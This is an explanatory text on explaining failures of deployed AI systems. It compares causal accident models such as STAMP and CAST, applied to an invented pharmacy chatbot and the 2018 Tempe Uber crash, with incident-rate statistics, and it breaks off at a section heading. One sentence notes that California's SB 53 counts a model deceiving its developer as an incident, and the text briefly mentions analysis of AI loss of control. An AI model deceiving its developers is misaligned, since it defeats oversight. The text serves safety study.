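# Causal accident models and incident statistics in explaining failures of deployed AI systems

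## Two ways to explain a failure of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the people, procedures and organisations that run it. Such systems answer customers' questions, steer cars, screen job applicants and help officials decide who receives a benefit, and some of them cause harm. People can learn from that harm in two ways. Investigators study a single failure to work out what caused it. They usually decide what to look for using an accident model, which is a general account of how accidents happen. Analysts of incident data gather many failures and ask how often they occur, where, and whether they are becoming more common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls the first approach single-incident causal analysis and the second aggregate cross-incident analysis. Both are new to AI and borrow heavily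 from older industries such as aviation and chemicals.

### An invented case

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the chatbot replies that the usual dose is fine. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of internal bleeding, and four days later she is in hospital.

The chain's investigator asks why this failure happened and finds that the software supplier had updated the model six weeks earlier, and that the new version often skipped an instruction to pass questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. The supplier had tested the update on general questions only. A pharmacist used to read a sample of conversations every day, but the chain had cut this to once a week to save money. Two customers had already complained about similar answers, on a form that went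 to the marketing department. Each of these is a contributory factor, meaning a decision, condition or event that an analyst identifies as having helped cause a failure. The investigator's conclusion is a causal claim about one event. It rests on the counterfactual that if the complaints had reached a pharmacist, someone would probably have switched the function off before this customer asked.

The chain needs its logs to find out how often such failures happen and under what conditions, because these are questions about a population of conversations. In six months the chatbot held 400,000 conversations, of which 8,000 concerned drug combinations. A pharmacist rereads all 8,000 and finds six dangerous answers. That is 15 per million conversations, or 750 per million conversations about drug combinations. Both figures are correct, but a press officer would probably cite the first and a plaintiff's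 lawyer the second. Two of the dangerous answers came from the 6,000 drug-combination conversations before the update and four from the 2,000 after it, so the rate rose from 0.33 to 2 per thousand.

The update may not have caused this particular answer, because the old version also occasionally gave dangerous advice. If the two periods were otherwise alike, and the update prevented no errors that the old version would have made, then the update produced (2 − 0.33) / 2, or about five in six, of the later errors. We cannot tell from this fraction whether this customer's answer was one of them. The assumptions are also open to doubt, since customers may have asked harder questions in winter. And with only six events, chance alone would put four or more of them in the last quarter of the conversations about 4% of the time.

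The investigator's finding also doesn't provide a rate, however well the evidence supports it. The same causal story fits a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer a year and a chatbot that gives one an hour. The weekly reading was in place during thousands of conversations that ended harmlessly. To learn how much it raised the risk, the chain would have to compare weeks with and without daily reading, and count all conversations, including those that went well. The chain can use the causal finding to decide what to repair, and the rate to help judge whether the chatbot gives worse advice than the telephone line it replaced.

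### Terms for harm and for counting

The vocabulary comes from two traditions, safety engineering and statistics, and the pharmacy can illustrate all of it.

| Term | Meaning | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that those concerned want to avoid | The customer's bleeding |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions are unfavourable | The chatbot approves drug combinations that no pharmacist has checked |
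| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | Each of the six dangerous answers |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A customer receives the same answer, but his daughter, a nurse, stops him |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which harm could have occurred | 8,000 conversations about drug combinations |
| Rate | The number of incidents divided by exposure | 6 / 8,000, or 0.75 per thousand |

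*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards before an accident, distinguishes hazards from losses because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. Nuclear plant engineers cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearby city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, even when the wind carries it out to sea. Similarly, the pharmacy cannot control which customers take warfarin.

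Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", a term that covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. An engineer who follows Leveson and Thomas would use "hazard" only for a state of the whole system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", whereas California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts as incidents some cases in which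 a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt.

These choices change the number of incidents. If only one of the six dangerous answers injured anyone, the pharmacy had one incident by the OECD's definition and six by the wider one. Sidhu and colleagues list another unsettled problem, which is whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many. The four answers after the update could count as four incidents or, because they came from a single defective release, as one.

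### Accident models, from dominoes to control

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, begins its history of accident models with early twentieth-century workplaces and Heinrich's 1931 domino model. In that model, an accident is the last domino to fall in a row, and removing an earlier domino prevents it. Engineers still reason about chains of events this way. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under operating pressure, and fragments injure someone. A barrier, a stronger component or a better procedure can break the chain at any link.

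An analyst who knows the probability of each link in a chain can also combine them into a probability for the whole chain. Fault trees, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s, do this for many branching chains at once. The calculation assumes that the links fail at random and in known ways. Leveson and Thomas mention a manufacturer who calculated that cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

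Another weakness of causal chains is that somebody has to decide where they start and what joins the links. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, illustrates this with an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot meant to steer towards a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. That letter stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven plausible explanations of the link between them, each of which leads to a different repair. They include the pilot's failure to verify the new course, a chart that did not match the computer's database, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for such databases.

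The psychologist James Reason replaced the dominoes with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defence with holes that represent its weaknesses, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers may have created years before. In the pharmacy, the narrow testing, the weekly reading and the misdirected complaints form are latent conditions. Researchers disagree about how far this model departs from the dominoes. Stanton and colleagues group it with theories that treat people and technology as one system, while Leveson and Thomas regard the slices as essentially another chain of failures.

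Charles Perrow, a sociologist, raised a harder difficulty in the 1980s with his theory of normal accidents. When the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads faster than people can respond, small disturbances will eventually combine into an accident. Such accidents are "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are rare. Leveson applies Perrow's term "system accident" to cases in which no part fails. At a chemical plant in England, programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged whenever a fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. The software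 had met its requirements, so a more reliable computer would have done the same.

Researchers then turned from the machine to the organisation around it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes safety as a problem of control at every level of society, from legislators and regulators to company managers and the staff who handle the dangerous process. People at each level look for cheaper and easier ways to do their work, and their organisation drifts towards the limit of what is safe. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules had each made decisions that seemed sensible locally, but none of them could see the whole system. After enough drift, an ordinary slip can trigger an accident, and if that slip had not occurred, another would have triggered it.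 The pharmacy's move to weekly reading is the kind of decision that adds to this drift.

Leveson built on Rasmussen's work with STAMP, a model that treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, which are conditions the system must meet to avoid a hazard. CAST is her procedure for applying the model to a past accident. An investigator using CAST on the pharmacy would ask who was responsible for keeping unchecked advice from customers and what information that person lacked. Over ninety years, investigators have widened their search for causes from workers' mistakes to include regulators' budgets. Of these models, only the fault tree and its relatives produce a frequency.

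### What aviation lent to AI incident databases

Incident statistics depend on records, and the model for keeping them was aviation. US law requires the airline industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. The country's accident investigators keep a searchable database with the time, place, weather, aircraft and phase of flight of each case, and add their full report when they finish. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database to give AI developers a similar resource, where a product manager or engineer could look up what had gone wrong with comparable systems. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) credited the safety of air travel in part to the industry's study of its own failures, and reported that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Decades of better safety systems and training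 also contributed to that fall, so the figure does not show how much the database contributed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, count several collections of AI incidents since 2018, of which McGregor's and the AIAAIC repository are the most prominent.

The AI Incident Database lacked two parts of the aviation system it copied. AI developers had no general duty to report failures, so the database's editors relied on those that had reached the popular or research press, as its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains. The database also had no equivalent of passenger miles, which aviation could use to calculate accident rates in addition to investigating each crash in detail. McGregor acknowledged that a search for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents, but that researchers could not easily show how the rate of such incidents was changing.

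### Where the positions divide

Leveson and other researchers in systems safety give priority to causal models. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. She argues that a failure probability describes unsafe software behaviour poorly, because software does not wear out or break at random but does what its developers intended in circumstances where that turns out to be unsafe.

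Analysts of crash rates and people who maintain incident databases start from records of many cases. An investigator who has studied one bad chatbot answer cannot tell a regulator whether such answers are common or increasing, or whether a rival product gives fewer of them. In their view, without data on how much a system is used and a basis for comparison, a persuasive account of one failure can lead people to spend money on the wrong repair.

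A third position combines the two. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that organisations in nuclear power and aviation investigate each accident in great detail but have few accidents to learn from. One remedy is to study near accidents as well. This requires a causal model to identify which small events could lead to a large one, and a count to show whether those events are becoming more frequent.

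The choice between these positions depends largely on evidence. A database built from press reports may reflect what journalists choose to cover more than the harm that occurs. Competent analysts may name different causes for the same failure, as the seven explanations of the Cali crash suggest. A system with a low rate of minor failures can still be at risk of a disaster. Both methods need logs, measures of use and records of who decided what, and developers have no common standard for keeping or reporting them. It is also uncertain how many failures either method has prevented.

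## The case for tracing failures to inadequate control

Leveson's argument begins with accidents in which every part of a system works as designed, such as the one at the English chemical plant. Testing each part separately therefore cannot show that the whole system is safe, however strict the tests. Safety depends on how the parts affect one another and on the conditions in which people use them. Engineers call such a property emergent because it appears only when the parts work together.

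Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups. Kroll and colleagues regard a score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, as a fact about a component, even when the benchmark has "safety" or "fairness" in its name. They accept that good components are necessary. But developers measure the score without the customers, staff and procedures that will surround the model in use. In the pharmacy, the same chatbot with the same score is much safer if a pharmacist checks every answer about drug combinations.

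One example is a model that helped American health-care providers choose which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black Americans spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a perfect prediction of cost would have carried the same error. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that a system may reach a hazardous state even when each AI in it behaves exactly as its developers trained it to.

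### Control actions, feedback and process models

STAMP represents a system as a set of controllers and the processes they control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It issues control actions, such as a command to brake, a staffing rule or a permit, and receives feedback about their effect. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its information about the process's current state and how the process will respond. One controller can also control another, as when a supervisor directs a driver and a regulator sets conditions for the supervisor's company. An AI model can be a controller or a controlled process, as Barrett and colleagues point out. It may control a car's brakes while its developers control it through training and monitoring.

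Accidents often begin when a controller's process model stops matching the process. A driver who wrongly thinks that cruise control is off will lift her foot from the accelerator and expect the car to slow. Her action makes sense given that belief, so an investigator asks why she held it, and may find that the dashboard did not clearly show that cruise control was on.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For a self-driving car's command to brake, they are:

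- The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it. A person steps into the lane and the car keeps its speed.
- The controller gives the command when braking creates a hazard. The car brakes hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car starts to brake when it can no longer stop in time.
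- The controller ends the command too soon or continues it too long. The car releases the brakes while the person is still in the lane.

Engineers can use this list to see where a safeguard against one kind of error might produce another. A rule that stops a car from braking for plastic bags may also stop it from braking for people.

STPA, the procedure for finding hazards in advance, uses the same list. An analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, and checks each control action for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out how those circumstances could arise, for instance through a wrong process model or a sensor delay. The procedure does not require failure probabilities, which Leveson considers unknowable for software. Experiments must determine how many hazards it finds in practice.

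CAST applies this reasoning in five steps. The investigator assembles the basic facts, models the control structure, examines each controller's part in the loss, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommends changes.

### The Tempe collision and its control structure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its experimental driving software. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's data from the last seconds before the crash.

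An investigator starts CAST by defining the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint. The loss is Herzberg's death, and the hazard is that a test car heads towards a person and nothing slows it in time. The constraint could be that the car must slow or stop for anyone in its path, including people who cross where they should not. The investigator then sets out the events without judging anyone.

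| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, by radar | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object, by lidar (a laser sensor) | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | No change |
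| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane, with a collision imminent | The software withheld braking for one second |
| About 1 | The same | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The same | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The same | The operator turned the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

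The car reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. The crash is a less clear-cut example than the chemical plant, because the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and many engineers would call that a component failure. But the misclassification led to harm through rules that worked as Uber's engineers had written them. Each time the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects with no direction of travel. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

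In the second step, the investigator draws the control structure. The software controlled the car's speed and steering, and the operator supervised the software. Uber employed 16 supervisors in Tempe for 254 operators. Its engineers wrote the rules for emergencies, and its managers decided how many people rode in each car. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Outside the company, Arizona decided who could test on its roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set national vehicle standards, and the city of Tempe laid out the road.

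Stanton and colleagues drew a similar hierarchy in their published STAMP-CAST analysis of the collision, adding a level for international standards and Volvo, which had let Uber switch off the car's emergency braking. They worked from press coverage and the NTSB's preliminary report, before the final report came out, so an investigator can now compare their findings with much fuller evidence.

### Why each controller acted as it did

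Investigators spend most of their effort on the third step. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

The software was responsible for braking, but Uber's engineers had restricted how it could brake in emergencies. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, the software waited one second, during which the operator could take over or a false alarm could resolve itself. If it still could not prevent the collision within its limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

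Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. Its fleet's history gave some grounds for caution. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended a test car, although the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking played a part. The restriction had serious consequences in Tempe. The recorded speeds imply that the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Immediate full braking would have prevented the impact or made it far slower.

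Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have been a second safeguard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Stanton and colleagues wrote that Uber's engineers had disabled the system because false obstacles would make the ride erratic. Volvo and Uber instead told the NTSB that the two radar systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake unit could not resolve two competing commands. An investigator who had only Stanton and colleagues' earlier explanation might have told the engineers to value safety above comfort. The reasons given to the NTSB point to a technical repair, which Uber made after the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working out with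 Volvo which braking command should take priority.

The operator was responsible for watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her conduct broke company policy. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin preventing the crash. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradict her account.

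CAST requires the investigator to ask why this behaviour persisted. People are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. The feedback this operator received from both the car and her employer suggested that all was well. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. No one had reprimanded her, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of her at work.

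Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's managers put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. When a new tablet simplified the note-taking, the managers gave both jobs to one person, which let them run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second person could also spot a hazard or remind a colleague to put her phone away, so simpler note-taking did not make that person redundant. The remaining operator also now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

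Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person on board. According to Stanton and colleagues, the governor, probably hoping for economic growth, had encouraged Uber to come to the state after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held a testing permit in California.

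### Flaws in the structure and the repairs

Most of these decisions had a defensible reason when considered separately. In the fourth step, the investigator examines how they combined. The engineers kept the system from braking hard because the operator could intervene. They also disabled Volvo's automatic braking system, which left the operator as the remaining safeguard in an emergency. The managers then removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no one whose main job was to notice that all three decisions relied on the operator.

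The software and the operator were also badly coordinated. The design relied on the operator to act during the second when the software withheld braking, but the car did not signal to her when it began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber had a similar gap between its departments. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people who cross the road illegally, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet this knowledge had not reached the engineers' design, and their software did not account for a pedestrian crossing there.

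Feedback to managers was just as weak. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. They also recorded a check only when it found a violation, so nobody could tell how often operators looked at their phones.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback, but the final report does not support this. The missing signal to the operator, the unwatched recordings and the self-assessments that nobody evaluated are all failures of feedback. Stanton and colleagues also cited a lack of road-testing standards from SAE, the engineers' association that defines levels of driving automation. SAE had published guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of operators, though they set no performance criteria and no authority obliged Uber to follow them.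 Although these corrections are not a major objection to CAST, they show how much an analysis depends on logs and interviews that, in this case, only the company and a federal investigator could supply.

Recommendations make up the fifth step. The NTSB issued six:

- It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them.
- It asked Arizona to require an application for testing, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review it.
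- It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.
- It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, with formal procedures for finding and controlling risks.

Most of these would create a channel of feedback or oblige someone to act on one.

Uber had already put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and no longer withholds braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Several of these changes affected what happens after the car fails to recognise a pedestrian, not its ability to recognise one.

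### What "operator inattentive" would leave out

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of an accident. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision. A database entry that read "operator inattentive" would therefore be accurate and would identify a major cause, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death.

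But a company that read only this entry would probably conclude that it should hire more careful operators and punish those who use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had already identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained nine. A month later, another operator was watching television at 44 mph. A company relying on the entry would not learn about the withheld braking, the disabled Volvo system or the missing colleague, all of which would have been just as dangerous with a different person in the seat. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

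Kroll and colleagues use the operator as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Blaming her protects the people who designed her job, much as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. Unlike a crumple zone, though, she had some control, since she could have put the phone away.

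The case is stronger evidence for a wide search than for STAMP. The NTSB found these organisational causes with its own methods, and its report is more complete than the STAMP-CAST analysis that preceded it. Stanton and colleagues tried eight methods on the collision and preferred AcciMap, a related technique that Rasmussen devised for mapping decisions at each level of society. An advocate of STAMP can answer that most organisations lack the NTSB's staff and experience, and that a fixed procedure helps less experienced investigators remember to look for causes beyond the driver.

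### Organisational errors that AI developers repeat

Uber's mistakes were familiar in older industries. Kroll and colleagues studied accounts of disasters such as Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and found six organisational errors that they also see among AI developers. They reject the idea that AI is so new that safety engineering must start from scratch.

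Two of the errors concern what an organisation knows. The first is poor risk perception, in which different teams each hold part of the evidence or make assumptions that nobody checks. Some engineers knew that Challenger's seals became dangerous in the cold, but the launch went ahead despite their warnings. Kroll and colleagues see the same error in AI developers that treat a benchmark result as proof of safety and ignore how people will use the model. The second is a culture of "no bad news". When Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found that rising interest rates threatened its bonds, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. According to the former employee Frances Haugen, managers at Meta ignored internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

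Commercial pressure weakens control in two ways. Companies reward growth and new releases, so staff come to treat safety reviews as a formality, and a review team without a veto cannot stop a launch. Constant haste also reduces safety margins. The US Navy submarine *Scorpion* sank after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Kroll and colleagues compare this with developers who believe they are in a race and release experimental products that others soon depend on.

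The remaining errors are assuming that a system is safe because its components are safe, and passing responsibility down to operators and users. A hospital makes the second error, and puts a nurse in the same position as Uber's operator, if it buys a chatbot and tells the nurse to check its advice when the nurse lacks the time or information to catch a dangerous recommendation.

Kroll and colleagues also describe software companies that do better. Google and other large platforms practise "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. The agreement gives engineers the authority to resist pressure to launch. It works partly because downtime hurts the company itself. Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to impose the limit where the harm falls on outsiders.

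Their evidence consists of cases they selected because something went wrong. These cases show that the errors can contribute to disasters in very different industries, but not how many developers make them, or how many organisations work in haste and suppress bad news for years without an accident. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the evidence for the proposed remedies, since few researchers have examined whether documenting models and datasets makes anyone safer.

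They also leave open whether STAMP itself must change for AI. An engineer can read the requirements for conventional software and compare them with the safety constraints. Developers specify a learned model through examples, and no document states what it will do with an input unlike any of them. An analyst who reaches the learned model in the control structure may therefore be unable to describe its rules or its process model.

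Tempe was a comparatively easy case because Uber's engineers could state and rewrite the rules about withheld braking and discarded positions. The pharmacy's chatbot has no written rule about warfarin to inspect. An analyst can still state the constraint that no unchecked advice on drug combinations may reach a customer, and have something other than the model enforce it, such as a filter that sends every question naming two drugs to a pharmacist. This gets harder when the model does many kinds of work and nobody can list the dangerous outputs beforehand.

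Barrett and colleagues have begun to adapt the method to AI. They provide prompts that help an analyst look for AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop, from the controller's decision rules to its sensors and delays, and they try the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They consider only a simple system in operation, not groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

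### Where the search for causes stops

Critics of systems models object that such an analysis has no natural end. An investigator can move from the operator to her supervisors, then to Uber's managers, and then to competition between companies and a state that wanted investment. In their AcciMap, Stanton and colleagues linked 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events to this collision, and derived 21 possible recommendations. Critics argue that if everything that preceded an accident counts as a cause, the investigator has no basis for choosing what to repair, and those most at fault can avoid blame because so many others share it.

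Defenders of the systems approach reply that the violated constraint determines which factors are relevant. A factor belongs in the analysis if it made someone less effective at carrying out a responsibility that helped enforce the constraint. In Tempe, the decision to remove the second person is relevant because that person could have helped ensure that the car stopped. The race between companies is relevant only through its effect on decisions like this one. The investigator stops moving up the hierarchy at the first level where nobody had the authority to enforce the constraint.

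The constraint test excludes some factors as causes. The NTSB ruled out the operator's training and experience, fatigue and the car's mechanical condition, none of which had weakened control of the car. Uber had never drug-tested this operator, despite its own policy, and the NTSB cited the lapse as a sign of a poor safety culture. But it also found that impairment had played no part in the crash, so the lapse is not a cause under this test, though it may well be a reason to expect other crashes.

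The reply depends, however, on how the investigator writes the constraint. If the constraint is that the car must stop for anyone in its path, the analysis excludes the city of Tempe. The city becomes a controller if the constraint is that the road must keep pedestrians away from fast traffic, because it had built a decorative brick path across the central reservation that looked like a place to walk. The wider constraint proved useful, as the city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Kroll and colleagues concede that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly, and two competent investigators may well draw it in different places.

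The constraint also does not show how much each factor it admits matters. Uber could learn from the analysis that a second person in the car, Volvo's braking system and a check on phone use would each have helped to protect Herzberg. To choose between them for its whole fleet, Uber would need rates, which cannot be calculated from a single crash.

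## The case for counting failures and measuring rates

Analysts who work with rates see the Tempe investigation as an example of how little even a thorough study of a single failure can show. The NTSB established why one test car hit one pedestrian. That finding does not show whether the test cars were more dangerous than ordinary cars, since human drivers also hit pedestrians on dark roads. It also does not show whether operator inattention was typical of the test cars' crashes. An investigation also cannot show that a repair worked. Uber's revised software braked early enough in a simulation of the crash, but it might also brake needlessly on other roads, and only the crash record of the whole fleet would show the net effect.

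State road safety officials in the US take this view of driverless cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in July 2026 that people should judge such technologies by consistent data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. A video cannot show how often a failure happens, and nobody can film the crashes a human driver would have had on the same trips.

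### Injuries as a subject for epidemiology

The idea of studying accidents through rates comes from medicine. In 1949 the Harvard epidemiologist John Gordon published *The Epidemiology of Accidents*, which applied his field's methods to injuries. Epidemiologists compare how often a disease occurs in different groups, places and seasons. Gordon observed that injuries vary in the same way and attributed them to a combination of the person hurt, the agent that does the harm and the environment in which the two meet. William Haddon, a physician who developed this approach further, became the first head of NHTSA's predecessor and later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

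*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI. It compares AI systems with pathogens because both have an exposed population of unknown size and patchy reporting. A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. To separate these, an analyst must first define exactly what to count and among whom. For the pharmacy, a question in the paper's format would be "Among website conversations in which customers ask about drug combinations, how many contain dangerous advice per month?" The first half defines the exposure and the second half defines the incident. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows the exposure, so Mengesha and colleagues have to estimate it from surveys and other partial sources.

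### Estimating a rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles, an observed rate of 2.0 per million miles. Another 10 million miles with the same cars on the same roads might easily produce 16 crashes or 25, so the analyst also needs to know how far the observed rate could be from the underlying rate.

Analysts usually assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Under this assumption, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval is 12.2 crashes, the average at which 20 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 30.9, the average at which 20 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Over 10 million miles, these limits correspond to about 1.2 and 3.1 crashes per million miles.

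If human drivers have 4.0 injury crashes per million miles on the same roads, the fleet crashes half as often, a rate ratio of 2.0 / 4.0, or 0.5. Dividing both limits by 4.0 gives an interval of about 0.31 to 0.77 for the ratio. The whole interval lies below 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 40 crashes on average, and 20 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such periods.

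The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of crashes, as these fleets with the same observed rate show.

| Injury crashes | Miles (millions) | 95% interval for the rate | 95% interval for the ratio to 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.65 to 4.67 | 0.16 to 1.17 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.22 to 3.09 | 0.31 to 0.77 |
| 80 | 40 | 1.59 to 2.49 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| 320 | 160 | 1.79 to 2.23 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

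The smallest fleet might be no safer than human drivers. An analyst needs roughly four times as many crashes to halve the width of the interval.

These ratios leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, which matters little if human drivers have covered far more miles than the driverless cars. Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below its human benchmark. Nearly all the uncertainty in that comparison comes from the 34 crashes, so it hardly changes whether the benchmark rests on 100 million miles or on trillions.

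The Poisson assumption is less likely to hold, because it requires failures to be independent and software failures can come in clusters. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, might give several dangerous answers after one defective update. The interval then understates the true uncertainty.

An analyst can also err by comparing rates that count different units. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A driverless car that covers 100 miles and then collides with a vehicle outside its fleet has one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Its record is the same as the two drivers', but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with their one crash in 200 miles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, a national rate of 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per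 million miles. Only the rate for crashed vehicles is comparable with a fleet's record.

### The federal order that supplies the crashes

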